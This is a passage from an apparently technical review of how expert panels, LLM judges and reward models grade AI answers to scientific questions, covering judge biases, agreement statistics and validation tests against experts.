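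Jafari and colleagues want to preserve the disagreement by having experts declare their framework before grading and researchers publish the ratings under each framework. They regard averaging as a policy choice, since it produces a standard that no expert holds. By contrast, *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* recommends training, practice examples and adjudication or consensus review. These steps have merit, because keeping every grade also keeps the graders' mistakes. Separate averages are also awkward for a lab that has to choose one system.

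The two sides disagree less if researchers treat facts and judgements differently. After grading alone, the experts could exchange anonymous written reasons. They could then change a grade if they name a fact they had missed, such as a reference that doesn't support the claim, but nobody would ask them to compromise on how convincing the argument is. A lab may not need a compromise either. If both camps prefer system X to system Y, the lab can choose X without deciding who is right about cuprates. If the camps prefer different systems, which one is better depends on a scientific question that is still open.

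### Can rivals agree on a fair description?

Physicists who disagree about the critical point might still agree that an answer describes the debate fairly. They would have to agree on what each side claims, what evidence it cites and how it answers objections, all of which they can check in the literature. Each side could grade the description of its own position, since its members know best whether an answer caricatures it.

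Experts would probably find it harder to agree on emphasis. Two of the duplicated NeurIPS papers in 2021 each had a flaw that one committee considered fatal and the other did not. Likewise, both camps might agree that an answer mentions the Lifshitz explanation, but one would complain if it got only a sentence and the other if it got a whole paragraph. Some experts may even deny that there is a serious debate. A survey of specialists could show how many hold each view, but not how much space a minority view deserves.

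None of these studies tested whether experts from rival camps can agree on how fairly an answer describes a debate, but a panel could test this with little extra work. Experts from both camps would grade the description of the debate separately from the argument, and researchers would compare agreement between the camps with agreement within them. If two experts from rival camps agree about the description as often as two from the same camp, the panel can report one grade for it, even if the argument needs two.

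## Building an automated grader

An expert panel has to grade again for every new model, so researchers can save work by automating the grading. They can put the panel's rubric in a prompt for an LLM judge, or train a reward model on the panel's grades.

### How an LLM judge produces a score

Suppose a judge is grading an answer about the specific-heat peak with the ten-point sample rubric. A short program first fills in a template with the grading instructions, the question, the answer, the rubric and the format for the result, such as one number for each of the five aspects. Some projects include other information, such as CLINB's report on which links worked.

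The language model then writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, based on the prompt and the reply so far. This means the explanation influences the score if the format puts the explanation first. Finally, the program reads the numbers from the reply, checks that they are within range and adds them up.

A setting called temperature controls how the model picks each token. At zero, it picks the most probable one. Suppose the judge is scoring the strength of the argument and assigns a probability of 55% to a 2 and 45% to a 1. At temperature zero it will write 2 nearly every time, so repeated runs won't show how close the decision was. At a higher temperature it will sometimes write 1.

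If the judge cannot search the literature, its only information about the field comes from its training data and the prompt. A judge trained before February 2026 would lack the X-ray evidence for quantum critical behaviour in LSCO, and might mark a correct mention of it as an error. Researchers can prevent this by adding recent results to the rubric.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which calculates token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then need a rule that connects these numbers to people's choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a grader prefers A is

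P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

For scores of 1.7 and 0.4, the difference is 1.3 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.27), or 0.79. The Elo formula used for CLINB gives the same curve in different units, where a difference of 1.3 is about 226 points.

Training reduces the loss, which is −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the expert's choice. The loss is −ln 0.79 = 0.24 if the expert preferred A, and −ln 0.21 = 1.54 if the expert preferred B. The training program adjusts the model to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the other one. The adjustment is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the answer the expert rejected, so it is nearly four times as large if the expert preferred B (0.79 against 0.21).

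The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged, so a score of 1.7 doesn't show whether an answer is good. A project that needs a pass mark has to find one by comparing the scores with experts' pass and fail grades.

### Do elaborate prompts help?

Developers have invented many ways to improve an LLM judge's prompt. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, compared five methods:

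- single rubric: the judge receives the experts' rubric in one prompt
- metaprompting: a language model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and examples
- list of items: the judge checks one item per prompt, and a program adds up the results
- criteria decomposition: a language model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program chooses their weights
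- prompt optimisation: software called DSPy tries variations of the prompt and keeps the one with the lowest error

Criteria decomposition and prompt optimisation need graded examples to tune against. Expert grades were scarce, so the team had one language model write responses to match a target score and another check the score.

The team tested the methods on four datasets that people had already graded: 235 school essays, 48 answers about biology techniques, records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier, and chatbots' responses to harmful requests. It measured the average gap between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 6, an average gap of half a point is an error of about 10%. These are the errors for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model:

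| Method | Essays | Biology answers | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Metaprompting | 13.1% | 12.9% | 13.3% | 43.6% |
| List of items | not tested | 14.4% | 8.6% | not tested |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6% | not tested | not tested | 23.5% |
| Prompt optimisation | 20.2% | 12.2% | 18.8% | 46.9% |
| Baseline judge | 28.6% | not tested | 12.9% | 34.6% |

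Dev and colleagues report that the single rubric cut the error by 9 percentage points on the DNA orders (12.9% to 3.8%) and by 25 on the harmful requests (34.6% to 9.8%). But the baseline judges, GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus models trained specifically for grading, were weaker models that also used a single rubric. The reduction therefore mostly reflects the better model rather than the simple prompt.

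The other rows support using a simple method. On the essays and biology answers, several methods did about equally well. On the other two datasets, the elaborate methods did much worse, and some may have failed to work properly. With prompt optimisation, four of the five models had the same error on the DNA orders, 18.8%. With metaprompting, four had an error of 43.6% or 43.7% on the harmful requests. These matches would be unlikely unless the judges were giving nearly every response the same score. Dev's team suspects that prompt optimisation fitted the artificial examples too closely.

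A plain rubric is therefore a sensible starting point, but some projects may benefit from a more complex method. Smaller models seemed to do better when they checked one item at a time. This reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 26.3% to 15.5%.

The report also compares GPT-4.1 with people, but only in a small pilot with non-experts. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded the 48 biology answers. After adjustment for differences between graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, where the difference was not statistically significant. Grading 47 essays cost about 19 cents with GPT-4.1 and $300 with one assistant. These results are a good reason to prefer GPT-4.1 to an untrained grader, but they are not evidence that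 it could replace a biologist, because the experts' grades were the standard for measuring everyone's error.

### Thousands of authors rate AI hypotheses

Most of RAND's datasets had rubrics that described what a good response contained, but evaluating a research idea leaves more to the grader's judgment. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with a far larger group of experts than any other study in this field.

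The team collected 121,640 preprints, of which 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. A language model extracted each paper's background, central puzzle and hypotheses. The team then gave only the background and puzzle to 26 models and asked them to propose hypotheses. Each author who took part first had to pass a short test on the rating criteria. They then received five of the models' hypotheses and rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and from 1 to 7 for how willing they would be to pursue it.

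Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 5,259 (about 5%) supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Those who replied resembled those who didn't in career length, publications, citations and previous work involving AI, but the team couldn't check whether the two groups differed in their opinion of AI.

These authors were deep experts in the strictest sense, since each rated ideas about a puzzle from their own paper. However, they rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible, more probable and less novel, and were more willing to pursue them. Some of this partiality is reasonable, because an author who has tested a hypothesis has grounds for thinking that a similar one is true.

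Senior scientists were less willing to pursue AI hypotheses, even after Bao and colleagues controlled for the scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability. The effect was small, with a difference of about 0.16 points on the 7-point scale between the least and most cited scientists in a field. Seniority was not significantly associated with the other three ratings, so senior scientists may judge the ideas much as junior ones do but be less interested in using them.

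All the authors knew that AI had written the hypotheses, so their ratings may reflect their feelings about AI as well as the quality of the ideas. The study can't separate the two. Comparisons between hypotheses are more reliable, because the authors were told the same thing about all of them.

### The judges' ratings

Three 2025 models acted as judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. They used the same rubric as the authors. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the authors' on novelty, feasibility or probability. The judges' scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale, while the authors often gave weak ideas very low ratings.

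A correlation of 0.35 is low, but part of the shortfall may come from unreliability in the authors' ratings. Usually only one person rated each hypothesis, so nobody knows how far a second expert would have agreed. Bornmann and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.34 for a single journal review. If one author's rating were equally reliable, even a judge that captured everything experts agree on would reach a correlation of only about 0.58 (the square root of 0.34), which is still well above the 0.35 observed.

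The judges also preferred AI hypotheses for novelty. In a separate test on 5,000 puzzles, DeepSeek R1 gave AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30, compared with 6.20 for the authors' own hypotheses. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave averages of 6.67 and 4.36, respectively. Scores for feasibility and probability did not differ significantly.

Bao's team treats the novelty gap as a sign of bias, but the survey can't confirm that because no experts rated the human hypotheses for novelty. The judges might be partly right. Si and colleagues' reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, also rated AI ideas as more novel, though by a smaller margin. To settle this, independent specialists would have to rate both sets of hypotheses without knowing their source.

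### A reward model trained on the authors' ratings

Bao's team then trained a reward model, starting from Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The training data were pairs of hypotheses rated by the same scientist, so a strict scientist's low ratings couldn't distort the comparison. Five hypotheses make ten pairs, but the team used only four of those pairs. When the team included pairs whose order the model could deduce from other pairs, accuracy was about 90% on the training data but below 60% on new data.

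The team also changed the Bradley–Terry loss to take account of how far apart the two ratings were:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(d − λm))]

Here d is the model's score for the preferred hypothesis minus its score for the other, m is the difference between the scientist's ratings of the two, and λ sets how much weight m gets. Suppose the scientist rated the hypotheses 8 and 5, so m is 3. If d is 1.3, the loss is 0.24 with λ at 0 and 1.87 with λ at 1. The higher loss pushes the model to move its scores further apart.

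The table shows how often each grader picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated higher, in pairs kept out of the training data. The last two rows cover one field each, and the others cover all fields.

| Grader | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, rating each hypothesis | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, rating each hypothesis | 43% | 41% | 55% |
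| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the two directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Bao's reward model for biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Bao's reward model for social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

Some judges scored below 50% because they often gave both hypotheses the same rating, which could never match the scientist's choice. Asking the judges to compare the two hypotheses directly removes this problem and shrinks the trained models' lead over the best judge to between 3 and 8 points. Even so, the trained models needed no web search, and the judges' direct comparisons changed when the team reworded the question.

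The reward model may also have learned the authors' biases. Its prompt included the scientist's hypotheses, so it could have gained accuracy by scoring similar ideas as more probable and less novel. Senior scientists' reluctance is less of a concern because the team didn't train the model on willingness to pursue an idea.

### Does the model agree with experts better than they agree with each other?

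Bao's team says that its reward models exceed the agreement between human reviewers, which it puts at 61% based on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. The team took pairs of papers from the same conference and checked how often, for example, the reviewers listed first and those listed second ranked the two papers in the same order.

The comparison is weak because the tasks differ so much. The conference reviewers scored whole papers, many of them in computer science, while the authors rated short hypotheses on separate aspects. The two papers in a pair also usually had different reviewers, so a strict reviewer could reverse their order. In the survey, one scientist rated both hypotheses, which removes that source of disagreement.

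Even on the same task, a program could agree with reviewers more than 61% of the time. Suppose each reviewer has a 73% chance of ranking two papers in the order the field as a whole would choose, and reviewers make mistakes independently. Two reviewers will then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%, of the time. A program that always gave the field's order would match each reviewer 73% of the time, and it would need no information beyond what reviewers collectively have.

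A fairer benchmark would have a second scientist from the same specialty compare the same pairs of hypotheses. Until someone collects those comparisons, the 69% result shows that the authors' views on novelty in biology are partly predictable, but not that the model predicts them better than a colleague would.

### Known biases and how to reduce them

LLM judges can change their verdict when the same two answers appear in a different order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science news articles. When the judges had to choose a winner, reversing the order changed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Judges usually favoured the summary placed next to the article in the prompt.

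These summaries were very similar, which makes the test unusually hard. Order bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). But close comparisons also determine which of two good systems ranks first.

Position bias varies widely between judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on answers to general chatbot questions, showing each pair in both orders. A fair judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 points. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave highly repeatable verdicts but were still off by more than 10 points, so repeating a comparison in the same order won't reveal the bias.

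The task matters as well as the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4 points in that study. But when it compared pairs of summaries in both orders in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose whichever summary came second both times for 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times for only one.

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie, which doubles the number of judgments. Zarei and colleagues also let judges call two summaries equal and had them assess each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Scoring one answer at a time avoids this bias, but the order of the scores in the rubric can still affect the grade. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) counters this by rotating the scores so that each appears equally often in every position, then combining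 the results.

Evidence on whether automated judges favor longer answers is mixed. In Zarei's study, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Some of those wins may be deserved, since a longer summary can include more. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. The two studies used different texts and prompts, so a project should test its own judge with padded answers, just as it would test a panel.

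Limiting length helps only if the limit is enforced. When Zarei's team asked for summaries of a certain length, between 7% and 60% of first drafts came within 10% of the target, depending on the model. A program then counted the words and sent drafts back until they fit. After that, the longer summary won only 57% of the time.

A judge may also prefer text written by itself or by similar models. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes one explanation, which is that judges favour text they find predictable, including their own. The effect doesn't always appear. Zarei's team found that a model used as both writer and judge did not, overall, favour its own summaries more than the other judges did.

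*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a majority vote among at least three different models. This should reduce the effect of any one model's preference for its own work, but not of a preference they all share. For example, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash come from different companies, yet both rated AI hypotheses as more novel than human ones. A project can check for a shared preference by mixing specialists' answers with the AI answers and having experts grade a sample of both without knowing which is which.

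Leniency is harder to correct with a prompt. When Bao's team told judges to give clearly poor hypotheses a 1 and clearly excellent ones a 9, the standard deviation of their ratings rose by only 0.33 points. Stretching the scores afterwards would make their range look more like the experts', but hypotheses with the same score would still be tied.

Direct comparison forces the judge to choose between two answers, though the improvement can be smaller than it looks. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on novelty from 30% to 53%, but random guessing would give 50%. The judge also can't reject both answers. For a project that needs to find bad answers, training on experts' ratings is more promising, if the experts gave enough low ratings for the model to learn from.

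## Testing an automated grader against experts

An automated grader can match the grades that developers used to build it and still do badly on new work. Researchers should therefore test it on responses that weren't used to write its prompt or train it. Several experts should grade each response independently, using the same criteria and information as the automated grader. How closely the experts agree with each other shows how closely to expect the automated grader to agree with them.

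*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) follows most of this plan. Three senior physicians who hadn't worked on the rubrics checked 159 AI answers about 53 diseases and conditions. They couldn't see each other's verdicts or the automated grader's. The grader would pass if its rate of agreement with their majority vote was at least the physicians' lower quartile, or if the 95% confidence interval for its rate included the physicians' average.

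Basing the pass mark on the physicians' own performance is better than choosing a round number. But the second condition is easier to meet with a small sample, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval, which is more likely to include the physicians' average. All 159 answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the test can't show whether the program grades other models' answers fairly.

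### Why a judge may match a panel better than one expert does

Averaging several experts' grades reduces the effect of each expert's preferences and mistakes. An automated grader that mostly follows the experts' shared view can therefore give grades closer to the average than a typical expert's.

If the shared view accounts for 40% of the variance in each expert's grades, one expert's grades would correlate 0.52 with the average of three colleagues' grades. A judge that reproduced the shared view perfectly would correlate 0.82 with the same average. Even a judge whose grades correlated only 0.7 with the shared view would reach 0.57, which is higher than the expert's correlation.

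A comparison is fair only if it measures the automated grader and each expert against the same target. A study that compares its grader with a panel's average, but its experts only with each other, makes the grader look better than it is. Close agreement between the grader and the experts may also reflect a shared bias, such as a preference for long answers.

### The ScholarQA-CS2 study

In March 2026, Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested the judge behind ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of real users' questions about computer science. AI systems answer these questions with long reports that cite papers. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash (a 2025 model), gives each report four scores, and the overall score is their average:

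- answer recall: how many of the necessary points the report covers
- answer relevance: the share of paragraphs that address the question
- citation precision: the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to
- citation recall: the share of claims that their citations fully support

The team hired five freelance graders, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree. For each of 200 questions, two graders read reports from three systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes. The three reports in a set make three pairs, so this produced 600 comparisons.

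The experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of the comparisons, and the judge agreed with them on 51.6%. Hwang's team concludes that the judge agrees with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. The difference could easily be due to chance, since each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points even if we treat all 600 comparisons as independent.

However, the judge matched the experts only 62.4% of the time on comparisons where both experts gave the same verdict, which should have been the clearest cases. A third expert wouldn't have matched them every time either, but the study had only two experts per comparison, so it can't show how much better a third would have done.

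Five other judges, all 2025 models, gave similar results. Their agreement with the experts ranged from 51.5% to 57.1%. The judges' overall scores correlated strongly with each other (0.73 to 0.92), so adding more judges would probably not correct many of their errors.

### Ranking systems and judging single reports

System-level agreement was higher than instance-level agreement. Hwang's team measured both with Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total (the team's version also adjusts for ties). These are the final rankings:

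| System | Experts | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (the institute's own system) | 1 | 1 |
| ScholarQA-CS2-SFT (a smaller version) | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

The judge and the experts ordered 11 of the 15 pairs the same way and four the opposite way, so tau is 7/15, or 0.47. The reported figure is 0.40, perhaps because the team averaged two sets of questions. For single reports, tau was only 0.25.

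Averaging explains most of this difference. Suppose system A is better than system B by 0.2 points on average, and the judge measures the gap on each question with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 point. The judge will score A higher on about 58% of questions. Over 100 questions, the standard deviation of the error in the average gap falls to 0.1 points, and the judge will score A higher overall about 98% of the time. A judge can therefore be useful for choosing between systems even when its score for a particular report is too noisy to help much in deciding whether to trust that report.

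Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias for or against one system. Three of the four reversed pairs involve Elicit, which the judge ranked second and the experts fifth. Without Elicit, the reported tau rises from 0.40 to 0.70. The team suspects that converting Elicit's reports to a common format harmed them, and experts often found the reports' claims confusing. That explanation may be right, but the 0.70 still deserves caution because the team removed Elicit after seeing the disagreement, and with only five systems left, reversing a single pair changes tau by 0.2.

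### Ties and similar systems

Comparisons where one expert called a tie and the other chose a winner count as disagreements in the 55.0% figure. Hwang and colleagues say that giving these cases half credit raises agreement to 82.9%. But the experts disagreed on 45% of comparisons, so half credit could raise the figure to 77.5% at most. The 82.9% makes sense if the team gave full credit. In that case, the experts chose opposite winners on about 17% of comparisons, and most of their disagreements were about whether there was a winner.

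The judge produces fractional scores, which rarely tie exactly, so the team counted two scores as tied if they were close enough. They chose the cut-off that gave the judge about as many ties as the experts. This is reasonable, but the 51.6% depends partly on that choice.

The choice of systems mattered even more:

| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
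| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Three of very different quality | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| Two of very different quality | 73.1% | 83.7% |

When the systems differed greatly, the judge agreed with the experts more often than the experts agreed with each other, as expected from the argument about panels. When the systems were close, it did much worse than a second expert. A developer comparing two versions of a good system needs the judge most for these close comparisons. Agreement rates from different studies are also hard to compare, because a study can get a high rate just by including a poor system.

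### Did the experts and the judge use the same criteria?

The judge scored four specific qualities, while the experts awarded medals according to their own preferences. To see how much this mattered, the team also had experts grade the same four qualities. On 20 questions, the judge's scores for answer recall agreed with the experts' medals in 25.0% of comparisons and with the experts' recall grades in 58.3%.

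The experts chose which claims to check, and often chose different ones from the automated judge. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked 80 claims the judge had also checked. Their verdicts on whether a claim had full support matched the judge's in 69% of cases. For whether an individual citation backed up its claim, the figure was 75%. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge had called a claim fully supported and the researcher had not. A project that uses such a judge should expect it to miss weak citations.

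### Do judges grade like near-experts?

Hwang's team also tested whether expertise affects agreement with the judge. In the near-expert condition, four of the five graders each chose five benchmark questions that suited their expertise. In the deep-expert condition, each of the five wrote five questions about topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research.

| | Near-experts | Deep experts |
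|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20 | 25 |
| Comparisons | 60 | 75 |
| Agreement with the judge on overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The team concludes that LLM judges can grade like near-experts but can't yet reproduce the judgement of deep experts. This is plausible, since a model may have learned the claims common in a field's papers without learning which ones its specialists distrust.

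The evidence for it is weak, though. The difference of 7.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about −9 to 24, even if we treat the comparisons as independent, which they are not, because each question supplied three and each grader supplied 15.

The two conditions also used different questions. People who write their own questions know what they hoped to learn, which is information a judge doesn't have. Some of the lower agreement may therefore come from these private expectations rather than from expertise. The deep-expert condition added a fifth grader, whose field was mathematics, and replaced Elicit with FutureHouse's Falcon. Removing Elicit should have raised agreement, if anything, which slightly strengthens the team's case.

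On separate criteria, deep experts agreed with the judge less often than near-experts did on citation recall (53.3% against 63.3%) but more often on relevance (54.7% against 43.3%). When the team showed graders 151 of their disagreements with the judge about relevance, they kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time in both conditions. Near-experts more often switched to the judge's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. The team reports a p-value of 0.004 for this contrast, but its test assumes that the 151 decisions are independent, though at most five people made them.

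A better experiment would give both groups the same reports and assign at least two deep experts to each question. If the deep experts agreed with each other much more often than with the judge, the judge would be missing something they share. If they also disagreed with each other, their lower agreement with the judge would be little evidence of what it lacks.

### Scientists' votes

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on a much larger set of votes. On its website, researchers ask questions about the scientific literature, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The first 102 researchers cast 13,204 votes. The team selected 2,000 votes in which the researcher had chosen a winner, divided equally among four broad fields. They then asked 12 models released in 2025 to pick the answer the researcher had preferred.

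The best judge, OpenAI's o3, matched 65.1% of the votes, compared with 50% for guessing. A second researcher from a similar background, who voted on 400 of the comparisons, agreed with the original voter much more often, 82% of the time. That check seems to have included ties, which makes it harder than the judges' task.

Researchers probably agreed more often than in Hwang's study because ties were rare (about 7% of votes, including "both bad") and the models varied widely in quality. The strongest and weakest of the 23 models were 311 Elo points apart, so the strongest should beat the weakest about 86% of the time.

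Newer judges may match SciArena's votes more often. On a related task, however, *DSArena* (2026) reported in November that untrained LLM judges still differed systematically from users when comparing data analyses. Results from Bao and colleagues' reward models suggest that training on experts' preferences can help.

### Physicians' labels and expert ratings of papers

Automated graders agree more closely with experts when the questions are narrow. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical advice, scores responses on specific criteria, such as whether they tell the user when to seek emergency care. OpenAI compared the original grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians who had labelled the same responses.

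Macro F1 measures how well an automated grader's labels match those of experts. *ClinConsensus* (2026) describes it as the average of two scores, one for criteria that are met and one for criteria that aren't. Each score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of times the grader used a label correctly, FP the number of times it used the label incorrectly, and FN the number of times it should have used the label but didn't. Suppose physicians label 80 of 100 criteria as met. A program that labels every criterion as met matches the physicians' labels 80% of the time, but its two F1 scores are 0.89 and 0, so its macro F1 is 0.44.

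According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme. *MeditronFO* (2026) later tested Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, on the same 29,511 judgements. The model scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for a physician against colleagues who labelled the same response.

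*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports a less favourable result on 52 of the original English cases. Its graders' agreement with physicians scored 0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728 for agreement between physicians. The larger sample deserves more weight, but a grader can match physicians overall and still fall short on a particular set of cases.

Two graders can match physicians equally well and still give different scores. *MeditronFO* compared its own scores for one model with the scores OpenAI had published. Its grader scored the model 6.4 points lower on one part of HealthBench and higher on two others. Because the differences go in both directions, scores from different graders can't be ranked together, even after subtracting a constant.

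Automated judges do worse when they have to rate the quality of research. In *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used data from H1 Connect, a website where biomedical experts recommend papers and rate them as good, very good or exceptional. In the first task, models read abstracts and tried to separate papers with at least three recommendations from those with none. In the second, they tried to predict the rating of papers with only one recommendation.

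| Model | Recommended or not (guessing: about 50%) | Which of three ratings (guessing: 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, without examples | 68.5% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5, with its best set of six examples | 71.9% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained on thousands of expert decisions | 84.0% | 46.3% |

With training, GPT-4o-mini (2024) beat the larger, newer GPT-5 (2025) on both tasks, although its ratings correlated only 0.36 with the experts'. Its success on the first task may be partly misleading, because a paper without a recommendation may be one that no H1 Connect expert read, and the models' pretraining data may show which papers from 2010 to 2020 became famous.

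The second task resembles comparing similar systems, since every paper was good enough for someone to recommend. Only one expert rated each paper, so there is also no measure of how often experts would agree with each other. A second expert who had read only the abstract might not have done much better than 46%.

### The alternative annotator test

Agreement figures alone don't settle when a judge can take an expert's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule for deciding. It asks whether the judge represents the rest of a panel about as well as each of its members does:

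1. At least three experts and the judge grade the same responses. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 responses, and at least 30.
2. Researchers set one expert aside. For each response, they check whether the judge's grade or that expert's grade is closer to the remaining experts' grades.
3. They calculate how often the judge is at least as close as the expert, and how often the expert is at least as close as the judge. A tie counts for both.
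4. A t-test checks whether the judge's share is greater than the expert's share minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost. The suggested ε is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. Researchers repeat steps 2 to 4 for every expert and correct for running several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

Suppose the judge is closer on 25 of 100 responses, the expert is closer on 30, and they tie on 45. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.70 and the expert's is 0.75. With the allowance ε at 0.2, the p-value is 0.023, and if the results for two other experts are the same, the judge passes even after the correction. With ε at 0.1, the p-value is about 0.25 and the judge fails. The result can therefore depend on an allowance that researchers choose. The suggested allowance is largest for experts because their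 time is expensive, but wrong grades may also do the most harm on questions that need expert graders.

The test treats the remaining experts' collective view as the best available stand-in for the truth. On a contested question, this can reward a judge for giving a middle grade. For example, three physicists might give an answer a 2 and three might give it a 0. If we set aside one who gave a 2, the typical distance (root mean square) from that grade to the other five is 1.55, while the distance from a grade of 1 is exactly 1. These distances are the same whichever physicist we set aside, so a judge that gives a 1 beats all six, although none of them gave that grade. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test predicts the panel's average or, for categories, its majority vote.

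A weak automated grader can also pass when most responses have the same grade. In one dataset, human graders gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency. A small Mistral model passed on that criterion because it also gave mostly top scores, even though its scores across the whole dataset correlated only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to responses with rare grades. Researchers should also report kappa or a similar statistic.

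The original experiments tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. At least one model passed on every dataset except a set of expert comparisons between chatbots' conversations, which is the task closest to grading AI answers.

### Newer judges and panels that share the work

The original test works best when the same people grade everything, which few expert projects can arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human grades for each response, replaces one at random with the judge's grade, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on many random resamples of the responses. The judge passes if, with 95% confidence, the replacement raises disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10%. For example, if the human alpha is 0.40, alpha with the judge included must stay above 0.34.

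The team tested 18 models, including 2026 models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for reasoning first, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). Counting each model's best prompt raised this to 95 (47%), although choosing the best of several attempts makes passing by chance more likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 datasets with at least one prompt, but no model passed on a dataset about persuasion. Few of these datasets resemble expert grading of scientific reasoning, so anyone using a model for that purpose still has to test it.

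Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a judge that graded at random began to pass when alpha fell below 0.1, because its grades could hardly make agreement worse. They found that about 100 responses are often enough. The earlier plan with 12 shared questions would provide 72 answers with three grades each, so it would need a few more shared questions to reach 100.

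For a contested question, Omar's team suggests running the test separately within each group of graders. In their simulations, a judge that followed only the larger group usually passed the ordinary test. Separate tests require at least three experts from each group to grade every answer.

### Correcting automated grades with a few expert ones

A judge that fails these tests can still save experts some work. In prediction-powered inference, the judge grades a large set of answers and experts grade a small random sample. Researchers use the experts' grades to measure the judge's average error, then subtract it. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends this as an alternative to building ever better judges.

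Suppose the judge gives 1,000 answers an average of 1.50 on a 0 to 2 scale. The judge and experts both grade another 100 answers, and the experts' average on those is 0.20 lower than the judge's. The corrected estimate is 1.50 − 0.20 = 1.30.

The estimate has two sources of random error. If the judge's grades have a standard deviation of 0.6, and the differences between expert and judge have one of 0.4, the standard error is

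√(0.6²/1,000 + 0.4²/100) = √(0.00036 + 0.0016) = 0.044

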